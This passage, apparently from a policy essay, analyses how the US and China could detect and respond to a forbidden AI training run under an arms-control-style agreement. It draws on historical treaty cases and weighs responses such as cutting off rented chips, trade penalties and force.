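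A secret site would give earlier warning if someone noticed it under construction. The greater danger is that a state uses declared, legally installed chips for a forbidden run. The draft START treaty had the same weakness with stored missiles.

Daley says that detecting a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". This is true for some uses of AI, such as breaking into computer networks, which a government could start doing within hours. But it would need much longer to reorganise its armed forces or industry around the model, and would need many chips to run it on a large scale. A late discovery could still leave a rival months to respond to those changes.

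### What would follow detection?

In his 1961 essay on nuclear disarmament, *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of being caught does not deter a cheater who expects no serious response. The Allies gave Germany little reason to expect a serious response in 1926, when they agreed to withdraw their inspectors despite reports of secret German arms work in the Soviet Union.

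The fastest response to a forbidden training run would be to switch off the chips. Foreign governments can't do that to chips inside China, and a new export ban would affect only future deliveries. But ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies was rented abroad. The owners of those chips could cut off access almost immediately. The American rule restricting these rentals may slow China's progress now, but it also reduces the computing power the United States could cut off later.

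Daley suggests escalating responses, such as extra inspections and then suspending access to each other's markets. Trade penalties would work slowly and would also hurt companies in the country that imposed them. Force is a worse option. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, but China has nuclear weapons, and attacking a data centre would accomplish little if someone had already copied the weights elsewhere.

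The remaining response is to leave the agreement and resume training. How well that works depends on who cheated. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and a secret training run gains the cheater six months. If China cheats, the United States is still two months ahead and has time to react, but if the United States cheats, China is 14 months behind and may never catch up. China therefore needs early warning more, although it might be more reluctant to let inspectors see how far behind it is.

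Daley proposes that the two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. That would shorten the two weeks for deciding in the example above and make it harder for a government to ignore a violation when acting on it was inconvenient. A cheater might still doubt that its rival would carry out the agreed penalty if that meant giving up a profitable trade deal.
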